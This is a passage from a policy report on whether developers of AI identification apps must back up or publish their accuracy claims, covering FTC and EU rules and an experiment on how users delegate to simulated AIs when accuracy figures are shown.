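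Like the term in Workado's proposed order, Apple's rule requires a developer who makes a claim to explain the evidence for it. But the rule covers health measurements, and the name of a mushroom isn't one in the ordinary sense, even if someone plans to eat the mushroom. The 95.07% claim appears in Apple's store without a test set or a method. Apple's general rule that store pages must describe apps accurately still applies to the claim, but it doesn't require the developer to publish any evidence.

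### Apps with no duty to publish anything

The table applies these rules to some common types of app.

| App | Needs evidence for an accuracy figure it advertises in the US | Has to publish its performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names birds, plants or insects | Yes | No |
| Names mushrooms | Yes, and perhaps scientific evidence if it says what is safe to eat | No |
| Detects AI-written text, sold to the public | Yes | No |
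| Detects AI-written text, sold to schools for exams | Yes | Possibly, in the EU from December 2027 |
| Checks skin for cancer | Yes, scientific evidence | Yes, under device law, and in the EU probably also under the AI Act from August 2028 |

Most ordinary identification apps therefore fall outside every disclosure duty described here. Their developers need evidence only if they make a claim, so the easiest way to comply is to publish no figure. They can also use a phrase such as "fast and accurate ID", which is much harder to disprove than a percentage. Strict rules on evidence might discourage honest developers from publishing imperfect test results, but they don't penalize developers who have never tested their apps and make no claims.

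### The FTC's 2026 statement on "accuracy"

In July 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly distort their AI systems' outputs for ideological reasons. The proposal has "accuracy" in its title but does not deal with test results. Under it, ordinary AI errors caused by technical limits would not by themselves break the law (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026). A mushroom app that mistakes a death cap for a field mushroom would normally be making this kind of error.

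The comment period ended on 31 July. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) that the proposal could lead the FTC to police speech. The digital rights group EFF also wants the FTC to withdraw it, according to *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026). The statement was still a proposal in early August 2026. The FTC can continue to bring cases like the one against Workado whether or not it adopts the statement.

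### Would developers publish their accuracy anyway?

Economists have an argument that disclosure laws might be unnecessary. Suppose three bird apps are 90%, 70% and 50% accurate, and buyers who see no figures expect each to be 70% accurate. The developer of the best app publishes its figure to stand out. Buyers now expect the other two to average 60%, so the developer of the 70% app publishes too. Buyers can then infer that the app still without a figure is the worst. Economists call this process unravelling.

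Unravelling works only if buyers can trust the figures and treat a missing figure as a bad sign. The speed-dating experiments cast doubt on the second condition. People relied on a model no more after reading a low accuracy figure than after seeing none, so the developer of a weak app has little reason to publish one. Buyers of identification apps also often can't check a figure, because there are so few independent tests.

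If buyers can't tell good apps from bad ones, they will pay only what an average app is worth to them. That may not cover the cost of making a good one, so good developers may give up. As the better apps disappear, the average gets worse and buyers offer even less. This is called the "market for lemons", after an American term for a bad used car.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how buyers behave in a market like this. Their 330 participants made 30 decisions each, judging whether skin marks were malignant, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AIs. Afterwards they learned whether the answer was right, and they earned a small bonus if it was.

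Good AIs were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten AIs were bad. The researchers refreshed the AIs after each decision, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

Some people saw only the AIs' names. Others also saw an accuracy figure for each AI, which was about 90% for all the good AIs and a third of the bad ones, and about 65% for the rest. The high figures for bad AIs were misleading, and represented AIs that do well in tests but badly in use because of problems with their training data.

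The next table gives the share of delegated decisions that went to bad AIs. The last column gives the calculated share if people picked at random among the AIs with a high accuracy figure.

| Bad AIs in the market | No figures shown | Accuracy shown | Random pick among high figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 10 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 of 10 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| 9 of 10 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75% |

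Accuracy figures helped people avoid bad AIs in all three markets, but only slightly in the worst one. Erlei and colleagues describe the 84.5% in that market as 55 percentage points too high. That seems too harsh, because three of the four AIs with high figures were bad, and people could not tell which. It is less clear why people in the best market did better than they would have by picking at random among the AIs with high figures.

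Accuracy figures helped people choose better AIs but didn't clearly change how often they delegated. With three bad AIs, people who saw the figures got about 1.2 more answers right out of every ten than people who didn't, and with six, about 0.8 more. There was no clear gain with nine.

In the worst market, people would usually have done better to ignore the AIs. Even someone who chose only AIs with high accuracy figures would have got a right answer about 34% of the time, while earlier studies suggest people get 50–60% right on such tasks alone. Participants in the two groups with nine bad AIs still delegated about a third of their decisions, despite 30 rounds of feedback, which is more than most users of a mushroom app will ever get.

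Another 30 people chose among nine bad AIs and one good one, but also saw the quality of each AI's training data, which was enough to identify the good one. Only 7.7% of their delegated decisions went to bad AIs, and they got about three more answers right out of ten than people who saw no figures. But they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even though the good AI was right 90% of the time. Answering the rest themselves lost them nearly a fifth of what they could have expected to earn by always using the good AI.

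Disclosure probably helps less in real apps than it did in the experiment. An AI that is right 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions is much worse than a coin toss, so avoiding it matters more than avoiding a mediocre bird app. Participants also saw the accuracy figures beside the choice, while app users may have to look for them. The experiment had no real sellers, so it can't show what developers would publish.

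Evidence from other markets helps fill that gap. Erlei and colleagues cite research on food labels, which found that makers of healthier products often volunteered nutrition information, while makers of less healthy ones often didn't. Compulsory labels also revealed which products were less healthy, and changed what people bought. Prominent hygiene ratings in restaurants also improved practices and led more customers to choose cleaner restaurants.

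Compulsory figures can have side effects, however. Public ratings of healthcare providers influenced patients' choices but also encouraged providers to select patients who would make their results look better. App developers could similarly test on clear photos of common species. Every developer might then publish a figure of about 95%, which wouldn't help users tell good apps from bad ones.
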